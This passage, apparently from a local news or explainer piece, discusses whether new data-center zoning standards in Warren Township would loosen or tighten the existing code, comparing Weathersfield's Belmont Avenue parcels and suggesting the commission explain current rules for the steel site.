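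Lauric may be wrong about the trustees' motives, but the suspicion has a sound basis in how zoning works. If a code prohibits every use it doesn't list, writing standards for data centers can turn a forbidden use into a permitted or conditional one. Weathersfield is close to this situation. Its code doesn't allow data centers on the Belmont Avenue parcels, either outright or as a conditional use, so new rules that allowed them there under strict conditions would loosen the code. The same rules would tighten a code that has a broad industrial category a data center might fit.

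Warren Township has not publicly settled which kind of code it has. At the 7 December meeting, Parker's commission could explain what the current zoning resolution would allow on the steel site if the township wrote no new rules. That would answer Lauric's objection before a resident raises it.
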